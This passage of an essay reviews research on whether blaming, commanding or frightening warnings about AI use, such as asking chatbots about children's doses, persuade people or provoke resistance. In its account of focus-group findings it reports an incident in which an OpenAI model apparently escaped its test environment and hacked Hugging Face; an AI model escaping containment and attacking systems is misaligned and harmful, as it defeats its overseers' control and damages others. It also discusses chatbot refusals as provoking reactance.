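Fanciullo and Hill, in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, reply that the useful part is stating the norm, which people can do without wanting admiration. The wish for admiration, they argue, makes the evidence worse, because some of those who join in don't believe what they say. *Virtue Discounting* supports the distinction: people thought better of those who seemed to promote a norm by example, and worse of those who seemed to want a reputation. Westra answers that few people are moved by pure principle, so a norm spreads faster if joining in also improves one's standing. Fanciullo and Hill accept that it may, but note that bad norms spread in the same way; for example, an office that admires enthusiasm for AI could shame people for checking the AI's answers.

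The fan-fiction writers who condemned AI while pasting from Claude are awkward for both defences. Their statements partly misled readers who took them as evidence of what the community thought. On Westra's account, the leaked tags then also damaged the norm, because a norm depends on people believing that others obey it as well as approve of it. Westra expects the fear of exposure to keep most people honest, but that fear is weaker when a habit is as easy to hide as chatbot use.

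Knowing how many people disapprove of a use of AI, and how confident they are, also gives a user only part of what they need. A parent who hears that thousands of people disapprove of asking chatbots about doses learns what others think, and perhaps that they have a reason, but not which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Refusing to be persuaded by benefits

Surveys found that most opponents of AI were consequence insensitive, meaning that their opposition did not depend on AI's consequences. This looks like dogmatism, and the researchers interpret it as a sign of intuition. In their summary of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, they say that someone who gives three different reasons for opposing AI, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, is probably feeling rather than thinking. They also found that people's moral attitudes to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions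 tended to go together, as if one general stance lay behind them.

A single objection to the AI industry's power could also explain both findings. Bowman rejects the arguments from electricity, jobs and poor-quality output one by one, much as the researchers describe, then finds that each makes more sense as a complaint about that power. An opponent with that complaint would offer several reasons that look weak separately, and would object to all four products because the same industry makes them.

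Refusing to weigh benefits is not irrational either. Most people would not agree to medical experiments on unwilling patients, however useful the results, because they believe that patients have a right to refuse. A novelist may likewise believe that nobody may use her books without asking, and would truthfully tell a survey that proof of AI's benefits would not change her mind. *Precarity and Solidarity* cautiously favours voluntary licensing deals because the writers in the study objected mainly to the taking of books without consent or pay. Evidence about how a company got its data might therefore change these writers' minds, even though evidence of AI's benefits would not.

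Bender and Muldowney also give some weight to benefits. They ask journalists whether what a tool would achieve is valuable enough to outweigh the ethical problems, and what evidence there is that it works. They plainly expect the answer to be no, but the question could be answered yes.

Not everyone who refuses to use AI is defending a right. A survey could help identify those who are by asking opponents of AI whether they would accept a model trained only on work whose makers had agreed and been paid. Those who said yes would be defending consent, while those who said no might hold another principle, such as a belief that certain kinds of work should be left to people, or might simply dislike AI. The appeal to consent also has little bearing on an adult who asks a chatbot about their own medication.

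## The view that content and messenger matter more than moral tone

A third group thinks the facts, source and remedy in a warning matter more than its moral tone. In their view, most people who read a clear message move a little towards it whatever its tone. They disagree both with people who think blame drives readers away and with people who think it changes norms, since both expect the moral part of a warning to have a large effect. On this view, a parent with a question about a dose needs a warning that describes a mistake they can picture, comes from somebody they trust and gives the poison line's number. An extra sentence about careless parents would do little good or harm.

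If this view is right, parents should respond to a warning in about the same way with or without added blame. Supporters have no such experiment on AI use, so they rely on research on political persuasion and on tests of messages about AI that varied the topic, the source or the wording.

### Small shifts in the same direction

The general claim comes from *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021), by the Yale political scientist Alexander Coppock. It draws on a long series of randomised experiments in which some people read or watched an argument about a policy and others did not. Supporters and opponents of the policy moved towards the argument by similar amounts, so they remained far apart. The shifts were small, typically about five percentage points, which would raise agreement from 40 readers in 100 to about 45. Ten days later, only a third to a half of the effect remained. In the one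 study that checked again after 30 days, the effect had not shrunk further.

Coppock's example is a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat tax. The article was polemical, calling the American tax agency a "rogue agency" and blaming corruption in Washington for the state of the tax code. Coppock and two colleagues studied 860 people recruited online and 518 policy professionals. They gave the article to some people in each sample, then asked everyone how much they supported a flat tax, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the online sample, reading the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among the professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29, though the increase for Democrats was not statistically distinguishable from zero. No group moved away from the article's position, although many Democrats presumably disliked both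 its author and its tone.

None of Coppock's experiments found a backfire effect, though he accepts that backfire has probably happened somewhere. He thinks researchers overestimate it because they confuse disliking a message with being unmoved by it. If he is right, angry replies to a moralised warning are poor evidence that it failed. A parent might resent a poster about careless parents and still become slightly warier of chatbots.

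Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested harshness more directly. During the 2016 US presidential campaign they ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people, using 49 real advertisements that either promoted or attacked a candidate. On average an advertisement moved viewers' rating of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction, and attacks worked about as well as promotion. The experiments rule out a large advantage for either tone. But the margin of uncertainty around the difference was larger than the average effect, so tone may still have affected the little persuasion that took place.

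Both the article and the attack advertisements accuse a third party, however, and not their own audience.

Other political scientists have questioned how far Coppock's results apply outside experiments. *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) is an online discussion of his book among five political scientists. In it, Eunji Kim and John Sides pointed out that most real political messages carry group cues, or signs of which groups hold which position. Coppock deliberately sets these aside because they can push different people in opposite directions. Sides added that survey experiments force people to take in information, whereas in everyday politics Democrats' and Republicans' opinions often drift apart. Andrew Little replied that this need not contradict Coppock, since the two parties may be seeing different information.

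These objections matter more for moralised warnings than for most messages. Blame can act as a group cue because it shows readers what kind of people disapprove of them. Outside an experiment, readers can scroll past a post that insults them before they reach the part about doses. And Coppock measured opinions about policy, which people can change without giving anything up, whereas heeding a warning can mean giving up a convenient habit.

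### Concrete harms and remote ones

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of AI risk messages, tested messages on different subjects. It surveyed 1,063 people across the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

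Messages about jobs did best and messages about children also did well, with little difference between the three versions. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic, such as stressing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. Of their findings, this one best supports the third view. Delivery still made some difference, since one first-person line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health.

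The survey ranks messages against one another. Because everyone surveyed saw messages, it cannot show whether even the top-ranked ones would change what anyone thinks or does. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction by saying that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. The researchers are also advocates. Their paper argues that the public must be mobilised to demand AI regulation, and Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for audiences likely to take such action.

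A message that people seldom choose as the most compelling can still persuade those who read it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and asked for their views on AI before and after. Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. For confidence in testing the ratio was 37, and part of that change may have come from the questions about testing, which differed before and after. Hou and colleagues could not tell whether readers had become more worried about humans losing control of AI.

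*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a fairly one-sided event at Harvard in March 2026, with a talk, a discussion and a question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 per cent lowered it. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so their responses are weak evidence of how someone would respond to a poster they glance at. A warning about extinction may also need more than one sentence of explanation, whereas most people already know what it means to lose a job.

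People also find a remote danger easier to believe once something like it has happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups that the research firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The script covered present worries such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then catastrophe, then proposals for regulation. In July, many participants found the catastrophes implausible. In August, Engagious added an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers they had taken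 for scaremongering now seemed real.

The incident may not explain all of the improvement, because Engagious changed other things at the same time. For instance, the August script acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood and dropped an argument that had worked badly. Engagious also does not say how many people took part. Focus groups can help explain why a message fails, but they are a poor way to estimate how many people it would persuade.

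If real cases work better than general claims, a warning about doses might be more effective if it described one wrong chatbot answer that hurt somebody. But a case can persuade people of more than it proves. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, however common the harm is, because people judge an event to be likelier when they can easily recall an example. That suits a campaign that wants the public to demand new laws, but a frightening story about one dose may also put a parent off asking a chatbot what a medical word means. Persuasive content can therefore make people too cautious even when it blames nobody.

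### Who gives the warning

In July, Engagious tried to make catastrophe seem plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Research on group identity offers reasons why the same source can divide an audience. The Hugging Face account that replaced the warnings did not require people to trust anyone's forecast.

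A larger experiment found that the messenger hardly mattered. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed Americans a short text that was either favourable or critical about AI's effect on the environment. Each version credited its claims to either scientists or the news, with almost no other changes. The 2,142 participants included a control group that read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the critical text lowered people's belief that AI would benefit the environment by 28 points when it cited a scientist and by 30 when it cited the news. The messenger made a clear difference to the answers on only one question in the study, which was about refrigerators.

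The two results are compatible. A scientist and a news report are both ordinary sources for a claim about electricity, but the head of an AI company is an unusual source for a warning about AI, and people may wonder about the motive. So a source's credibility probably matters most when people have a particular reason to doubt the speaker. For medicine doses, the relevant comparison would be between a poison centre, a chatbot company and a stranger online, and neither study made it.

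### Warnings that people apply to somebody else

One argument in the July script, that AI is making people dumber, did badly because participants who used AI did not think this was happening to them. They did worry about AI's effect on children's education and development. In August, Engagious replaced the line with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, slightly more so with liberals.

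Of all the messages in these tests, "AI is making people dumber" comes closest to criticising users. People could reject it because they disbelieve its claim about danger or because they resent the insult. Engagious attributes its failure to disbelief, but a focus group that rejects the whole message can't separate the two reasons. The replacement is at least as moral in tone, but it accuses the technology. These listeners seem to have accepted moral language when it wasn't about them.

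Someone who holds the third view would give the self-assured users Bender and Muldowney complained about a more specific warning. A parent who is sure that AI has not made them stupid can still accept that they might forget to mention a child's weight, because that warning describes a mistake and not the kind of person who makes it.

People also need something they can do about the danger. Engagious found that conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly but were more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation". The measures included government-run safety tests, compulsory incident reports and a switch for turning off an AI system in a crisis. Participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that the government would enforce them.

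Trippenbach and colleagues found a related problem in focus groups. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worrying message may therefore not lead people to act if they think the action it proposes is someone else's responsibility. A warning about doses can at least refer users to the poison line, though none of these researchers compared warnings that offered an alternative with warnings that did not.

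### Changing the words and adding an accusation

To test wording separately from content, Hou and colleagues gave the other 718 people in their experiment neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Half the articles described the systems in human-like terms, for example by referring to how they "think". The other half used terms such as "mechanisms" instead and kept the substance the same. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. This is good evidence for the third view, but it covers only one kind of style. Saying that a chatbot "thinks" doesn't blame anyone, so the result may not apply to wording that does.

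The largest set of tests, reported in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), varied accusations, though not against users. The report's advice to campaigners is based on research with 8,255 Americans. Of these, 7,867 took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, and the rest in interviews, group discussions and a pilot survey. In the experiments, people read a short message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions, while a control group answered without reading anything.

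Several messages, or "frames", changed what people understood about AI:

- Messages that described the people who choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results lowered agreement that AI does not need humans, by about 4 to 6 per cent relative to the control group.
- The claim that AI "amplifies" bias in society lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4 per cent.
- The claim that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased AI-generated content causes harm by 6.5 per cent. A version that mentioned bias but not power raised it by only 1.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant.
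- An appeal to justice helped people see how biased AI harms poor and minority communities.

The two "echo" messages are the closest FrameWorks Institute came to testing a moral accusation. The stronger one said that the powerful have lots of control and "the rest of us have very little", which puts the reader among the victims. If the difference between the messages is real, it counts against the idea that moral content adds nothing, and fits Bender and Muldowney's choice of target. But FrameWorks Institute compared each message with the control group and reports no direct test between the two. The messages also made different factual claims, one about bias and the other about who benefits from it.

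There are other reasons for caution about these figures. The three surveys tested 32 frames, but the FrameWorks Institute publishes effect sizes for only seven, which it chose to support its recommendations. When researchers test many messages against many questions, some results will reach statistical significance by chance. The surveys are also old for research on AI. They began before ChatGPT's release and ended before much of the rise in American concern that Pew recorded, so a message that was informative in 2022 may no longer be in 2026.

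### No test of blame aimed at users

None of these researchers varied the blame directed at the user while keeping the rest of the message the same. The table shows the role of blame in each test.

| Test | What differed between messages | What people were asked about | Where blame came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme and tactic | Which message was most compelling | No theme was about users' conduct |
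| Engagious | Evidence for catastrophe, and some arguments | Reactions to a script, and regulation | AI companies, for neglecting safety |
| FrameWorks Institute | Explanation, metaphor, value or culprit | Understanding of AI, and policy | Companies, government and society; users in passing |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or plain wording; catastrophe in a separate packet | Views of AI | Readers judged who was responsible for harm |
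| Brodeur and colleagues | Favourable or critical text; scientist or news | Views of AI, policy, and their own plans | Nobody |

The FrameWorks messages come closest to testing the effect of blaming users. Three of them include the complaint that "developers and users of AI technologies" are not held accountable for harmful decisions. But the complaint appears in a long passage about corporate profit and weak regulation, and no two messages differ only in whether they include it. Hou and colleagues instead measured whom people blame. They described cases in which an AI system caused harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and asked people to rank the user, the developer and the system by responsibility. The Doomsday packet did not change how much responsibility readers gave to users, so people can evidently become more worried about AI without becoming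 more likely to blame its users.

Most of these studies also measured concern, understanding or support for policies rather than people's own use of AI. Pew's surveys have shown that concern and use can rise together. Brodeur and colleagues are the exception, because they asked people how their use of chatbots would change over the next six months. Those who had read the critical text answered about 9 points lower than the control group on a scale from −100 to 100. The text described a harm to others, saying that AI could consume as much electricity as whole countries, but it did not reproach anyone for using a chatbot.

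This experiment is the best evidence here that a plain warning can affect what users intend, but it covers only intentions that people reported minutes after reading. The same text had no clear effect on whether people preferred an ordinary thermostat to one with AI, or on whether paying subscribers planned to cancel, although only 397 people were asked about cancelling. The experiment's most striking figure also depended on a hypothetical in which Google adds AI to every search. There was no third version that blamed users, so the experiment can't show whether blame would have lowered their intentions further, raised them again or only taught them which answer was expected.

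The FrameWorks Institute also reports that many Americans regard AI as an objective tool, so when it does harm they blame the person using it and not the technology or the company behind it. This is a second reason for Brown's suspicion about plain warnings. Researchers who compared a plain warning with a blaming one would therefore need to ask both groups whether they felt accused.

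## Does moral or commanding language make people reject advice?

In the moralised dosing warning, the order "never ask one" comes before the accusation of carelessness. Psychologists have tested orders far more often than blame, so it is easier to estimate how much an order puts people off. Their theory is about freedom and has little to do with morality, but it is relevant to moralised warnings because these usually contain an order too.

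### Losing a freedom and trying to get it back

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, divides it into four parts: people believe they are free to do something; an attempt to influence them threatens that freedom; the threat arouses reactance, which Brehm thought of as a drive to get the freedom back; and they act to restore it.

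The theory predicts that people resent losing a freedom only if they thought they had it, and that they resent it more when the freedom is important to them. A parent who has never considered asking a chatbot about a dose will not mind being told never to ask one, but a parent who asks every week, and who most needs the warning, may resent it. Some people also dislike rules in general. According to Reynolds-Tylus, they are more likely than others to smoke and to take sexual risks, so a campaign against such habits probably reaches a disproportionate number of them.

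The most obvious way for people to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing, a response called backfire. Reynolds-Tylus also lists indirect ways: people may come to like the forbidden option more, watch others enjoy it, take a related liberty, deny the danger or think less of whoever issued the warning. A survey that measures only obedience would miss most of these. A parent might call the poison line as advised and still conclude that the health agency exaggerates, which could weaken the agency's next warning.

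For decades researchers could not test reactance theory properly. Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly, so when a message failed, researchers often blamed reactance without further evidence. In 2005, Dillard and Shen found a way to measure it in two experiments, one on flossing and one on students' drinking. They asked readers how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message had made them, and had them write down their thoughts, which assistants sorted into supportive, neutral and negative. A model that treated anger and counter-arguing as inseparable parts of one reaction fitted the results best, and later studies of other health topics supported this.

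Researchers now usually also ask whether readers felt a threat to their freedom, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", because people get angry at messages for other reasons, including bad grammar. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested the order of events with 955 people and found that a perceived threat followed by reactance explained the results better than the alternatives.

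The extra question matters when a warning blames people. A parent may be furious at a poster that calls them careless, and object to its message, without feeling that it restricts their choices. This is not strictly reactance, though the anger may have the same harmful effect. Some researchers therefore think the usual measure captures any kind of resistance, whatever its cause.

### How much a "must" costs

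For *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), Richards, Curcio and Hall ran an experiment in April 2021 with 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated. They showed each person a post that appeared to come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. Some read "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible." Others read "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!"

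The forceful version raised the feeling of threatened freedom by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of threat was associated with a rise of 0.47 in a combined score for anger and negative thoughts, and each extra unit of that score was associated with an attitude to the vaccine 0.54 points less favourable, also on a seven-point scale. Multiplying the three figures gives a drop in attitude of about 0.24 points. Attitudes averaged 5.98, so readers on the whole remained strongly in favour of the vaccine.

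Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, and found broadly the same sequence, though the last step was weaker than the others. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that reactance consistently went with less persuasion, but the relationship was fairly small. A separate meta-analysis of 33 studies, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), gives correlations for several of the links, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

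| Link | Correlation | Results combined |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | .21 | 28 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | .17 | 25 |
| Anger and persuasion | −.23 | 42 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −.18 | 39 |

Multiplying the two anger figures, .21 and −.23, gives a rough overall correlation of about −.05. If half of all readers followed the advice, a correlation of that size would mean that about 47 or 48 in every 100 readers of the forceful version followed it, compared with 52 or 53 in every 100 readers of the mild one. That loss is modest, but it could add up to many people in a national campaign.

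Even this figure assumes that no other factor explains both the anger and the resistance to the advice. Researchers randomly assign the wording, so they can be confident that it causes the anger, but they don't randomly assign who gets angry. People who disliked the advice from the start may be both angrier and harder to persuade, in which case the anger explains less than it seems to. The calculation also follows only one route from wording to persuasion. "Must" may make some readers think the matter is serious, which would make them easier to persuade.

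Results vary a lot between studies. Ma and colleagues found that they differed with the kind of sample and with participants' age and gender, and Petrova mentions a hint that reactance reduces persuasion more among men. Ma and colleagues also found no sign that messages with more threatening features provoked a stronger reaction. These features included words such as "must", absolute claims, exclamation marks and explicit statements that the reader has no choice. Perhaps one "must" is enough to annoy people, or perhaps some features matter much more than others, which would be hard to detect because many experimenters changed several at once. Either way, removing the exclamation mark from a poster but keeping "never" may not help.

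Pavey reports five studies in which telling people not to do something provoked more reactance than telling them to do something. The gap was wider when the speaker had authority, and readers' sense of whether the request was legitimate helped to explain the gap. On this evidence, the order "never ask a chatbot" should cause more resentment than the order "call the Poison Help line", especially from a government agency.

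Stating a danger bluntly is easier to justify than giving an order, though it can still annoy people. Rohde, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer*, showed 799 US adults either a firm claim, such as "Drinking alcohol causes cancer", or the same claim softened with "may". The firm version annoyed people more, but it also raised their certainty that alcohol and cancer were linked by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Without this reactance the gain would have been 0.54 points, so reactance reduced it by about a fifth. It reduced the gain in belief in the risk itself by about a third.

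The true loss from reactance was probably smaller, because one of the three questions about annoyance asked whether the message overstated the health effect. Anyone who doubted the link would agree, so the measure of reactance partly repeats the measure of belief. The weaker effect on heavy drinkers, the people the warning most concerns, is a greater worry. Firm wording still raised their certainty, but by 0.31 points before subtracting the loss from reactance, compared with 0.80 among everyone else.

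A firmly worded warning about chatbots can also be inaccurate. "Chatbots get medicine doses wrong" would annoy some readers and convince others, but chatbots get many doses right. A parent who has seen them do so has good reason to think the agency is exaggerating.

### Frightening people

A warning can frighten people without ordering them to do anything, as the softer sentence about alcohol shows. Warnings often do both, and critics of alarming campaigns sometimes treat fear and commands as the same thing. Research on frightening messages is also much more encouraging than research on commanding ones.

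Researchers usually express the effect of frightening messages as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how widely people vary. According to Bigsby (2022), the main syntheses found that these messages improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a *d* of between 0.08 and 0.52. The loss through anger calculated above corresponds to a *d* of about −0.1. The figures are not strictly comparable, since studies of fear and studies of commands use different comparison groups. Still, the loss from commanding language seems small compared with all but the lowest estimates of the gain from fear.

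A 2015 synthesis on Bigsby's list, by Tannenbaum and colleagues, concluded that fear appeals work in almost all circumstances and identified none in which they backfire. The appeals worked better when they recommended something people need to do only once. That is a limitation for warnings about AI, because people have to decide whether to trust a chatbot every time they use it.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced readers that they could do something effective. Strong fear without that reassurance produced the most defensiveness, such as avoiding the subject or resenting the message. A frightening account of a chatbot giving a wrong dose should therefore work better if it includes the poison line's number. Blame takes up space that could go to the number, and it doesn't tell readers what to do about a wrong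 dose.

### Blaming people

The forceful messages used in experiments already contain some blame. Miller, McGregor and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, criticise an earlier study of organ donation whose forceful version began "Stop the denial!" and said that "a reasonable person would consent". The first phrase accuses readers, and the second implies that anyone who declines is unreasonable. Readers of that version felt more threatened and angrier, but nobody can tell how much of this was due to the blame. Any meta-analysis that includes such studies will count some of the effect of blame as an effect of commands.

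Experiments that vary moral wording are much rarer. Susanne Täuber has argued that people defend themselves when others question their morality, but that criticism of their competence can spur them to improve, because competence seems easier to repair. To test this, Täuber, Gausel and Flint (2018), in *Weight Bias Internalization*, asked 213 Dutch adults who considered themselves overweight to read an article about the cost of unhealthy living. One version ended by reporting that the public saw people with an unhealthy weight as immoral, and another that the public saw them as incompetent.

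Täuber and colleagues concluded that moral condemnation pushes people towards quick, visible gestures, such as collecting brochures about healthy eating, whereas being called incompetent makes them want to lose weight. The University of Groningen publicised the study under the title *Moral judgements directed at people with overweight have a disastrous effect* and applied the conclusion to smokers and anyone with an unhealthy lifestyle.

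The data don't support such a strong claim. Which article people read was almost unrelated to how much they wanted to lose weight (correlation −.01) or improve their lifestyle in general (−.09). The argument relies instead on a statistical model of what participants believed the public thought of them, and many surely held those beliefs before they read anything. Even in the model, fear of condemnation depended more on believing that the public saw them as incompetent than on believing that it saw them as immoral. Both groups also read an insult, so the experiment can't show the effect of either insult compared with none.

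A trial on eating meat comes closer to the comparison needed. Graça (2026) gave 1,070 British meat-eaters either a prompt to consider whether their meat consumption conflicted with their concern for the environment, practical suggestions for eating less meat, both, or neither. The prompt invited readers to notice a moral inconsistency in themselves without accusing them, which is a mild form of what a moralised warning does.

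Both texts made people feel pressured. The practical suggestions also made them less willing to cut down, while the prompt about values had no significant effect on willingness. This result challenges the assumption that helpful tips are safe and moral appeals are risky. One possible explanation is that the tips assumed readers had already decided to cut down when they had not. Giving a poison line's number demands less of readers, because a parent who wants a dose still gets one.

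Faunalytics' *Don't Tell Me What To Do!*, a summary for animal advocates, advises them to stop pointing out gaps between people's values and behaviour. The trial only partly supports this advice, because the prompt that pointed out the gap increased irritation but did not reduce willingness.

Blame may cause reactance by making people feel guilty. Miller and colleagues describe a study in which messages about the losses caused by a shortage of donors led to more reactance than messages about benefits. The researchers suggested that figures about deaths made readers feel guilty, and that guilty readers sensed someone was trying to force them. If so, the line about risking "a child's life to avoid a phone call" could feel like an order even without "never" in front of it. The guilt explanation is still a conjecture, which the researchers offered after seeing their results.

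Moralised warnings may also affect how people who already follow the advice see those who don't. In *Moralized Health-Related Persuasion Undermines Social Cohesion*, Täuber (2018) surveyed 1,568 people in four studies, including non-smokers, people of normal weight and employees with healthy lifestyles. Those who saw health as a moral duty thought worse of people who fell short and showed less solidarity with them. Surveys can't establish that campaigns created these attitudes. But if a poster about careless parents encouraged careful parents to look down on them, a parent who had asked a chatbot would have another reason to hide it from other parents. Why people resent those who seem to feel morally superior is a separate question from whether they resent orders.

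### Returning the choice to the reader

If people reject advice because it threatens their freedom, telling them they are still free to choose should make them less likely to reject it. Researchers have tested this by adding short statements such as "The choice is yours" before or after the main message.

In one experiment, 394 people read messages about exercise or nutrition in more or less forceful wording. Some saw a reminder of their freedom before the message, some saw one after it, and some saw none. The reminder worked equally well in either position. It reduced the extra reactance that forceful wording caused and, through readers' attitudes, indirectly affected their intentions. The effect on intentions was still present a week later, a longer follow-up than in most of these studies, but it does not show that behaviour changed.

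Offering people a real choice also seems to help. *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015), an experiment with 814 people, found that choice reduced reactance, most of all when the wording was threatening. Pavey found that people reacted less against prohibitions after a self-affirmation exercise, in which they thought about something they valued in themselves. Jokes are less reliable. Richards and colleagues added one to half of their vaccine posts, saying that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine. People who found it funny showed less reactance, but the joke also irritated readers regardless of how funny they found it, and this effect was larger.

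Reminders of choice, such as "the choice is yours", suit some warnings better than others. They are accurate for exercise, nutrition or an adult's question about their own tablets, because these mainly affect the reader. They would be out of place on a poster about children's medicines, where people who want moral content in warnings could fairly object that the reminder treats a duty to a child as a preference. A writer can avoid this problem by giving the reason for the duty and a convenient way to meet it, as in "Your child can't check the dose, and a specialist can, free, at any hour." That sentence contains no order or insult, but no one seems to have compared such a sentence with a reminder of choice.

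The warning can also come from the chatbot itself, as a refusal or as a moral remark attached to an answer. A refusal removes an option altogether, so under Brehm's theory it should arouse more reactance than advice against that option. It is also unusually easy to get around, since the user can reword the request or open another chatbot, which would bring back the danger, discussed earlier, of rephrased questions leading to unsafe answers. A moral remark attached to a full answer removes nothing, so any resentment would have to come from the judgement. These predictions are based on research on posters and articles, and people may react differently to a reply they asked for. The reply in the Rutgers case, which gave a telephone number without reproach, shows what a better answer might look like.

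### A weaker warning can still work

Reports of this research often say that forceful messages backfire. Petrova writes that commands can backfire, and Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, which publicised the second meta-analysis, has "bossy messaging backfires" in its headline. The meta-analysis compared forceful wording with milder wording and found that forceful wording made people angrier, and that angrier people were less persuaded. Neither result shows that anyone became less inclined to follow the advice than if they had read nothing.

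Suppose that 10 parents in 100 would ring a pharmacist about a dose if they saw no warning, 20 would if they saw a mild poster, and 15 would if they saw a harsh one. The mild poster is the better choice because it produces twice the gain. But the harsh poster still persuades five more parents to ring, and it would have backfired only if fewer than 10 had rung.

Three of the experiments compared readers' responses with those of a group that saw no message, or with the readers' own earlier views, and all three found some backfire. Bessarabova (2010), a doctoral study with control groups, found that strongly worded messages moved attitudes and intentions away from the advice. Participants answered immediately after reading or one or two minutes later, so the effect may have been brief anger.

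Miller and colleagues asked 1,350 people in England and Scotland whether they intended to donate their organs, before and after they read an article about the new system of presumed consent. The forceful version said that anyone unwilling to donate "must now opt-out", while the mild one said that they could always choose to opt out. With the forceful wording, intentions fell when the article reported that 400 people had died waiting for a transplant, and rose when it reported that 4,990 people had received one. These two articles differed in their facts as well as in whether they emphasised losses or gains, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of framing. *Message effects on psychological reactance* found no general difference in reactance between messages about losses and messages about gains.

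In the meat trial, the practical tips lowered willingness below that of people who had read neither text. None of these three results shows that moral blame caused a backfire. They show that people sometimes move away from advice when they feel pressured, even if the writer didn't mean to pressure them.

Coppock's political experiments found no backfire, but that offers only limited reassurance here because he didn't ask participants to give up a habit. Organ donors and meat-eaters were reading about their own bodies and diets, and a warning about chatbots is closer to that. Whether people turn against evidence that threatens their political side is a separate dispute.

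Whether an agency should use a commanding dosing warning depends on the alternative. An agency choosing between "never ask a chatbot" and "a pharmacist can check the dose for your child" has good reason to choose the second, since the first has a small, well-documented drawback. If the only alternative to a bossy poster is no poster, the agency should probably put it up.

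## Do people reject warnings that seem to threaten their group?

People can reject a warning even when they don't mind its tone, because agreeing with it would put them at odds with people they care about. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for judging evidence by whether accepting it would set people against their own group. This differs from reacting against an order, where people are protecting their freedom to choose rather than their relationships. A parent whose friends all laugh at worries about AI might find fault with even the politest warning about relying on it for doses.

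If Kahan is right, blame could lead people to reject a warning because it threatens their group, apart from any annoyance it causes. A warning such as "A safe dose depends on age and weight" takes no side between groups. But "Only a careless parent would ask" divides people into those who use chatbots and those who look down on them for it, and a reader who accepts the warning may seem to be joining the second group. Kahan's experiments did not use messages that blamed the reader, so this is an extension of his theory.

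### Why agreeing with friends can be rational

One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate but can greatly affect that person's friendships. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to being anxious about the climate, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Colleagues might shun either of them, so each is better off sharing the local view, and loses almost nothing personally if that view is wrong. But when everybody reasons like this, the public can't agree on the facts it needs to make policy.

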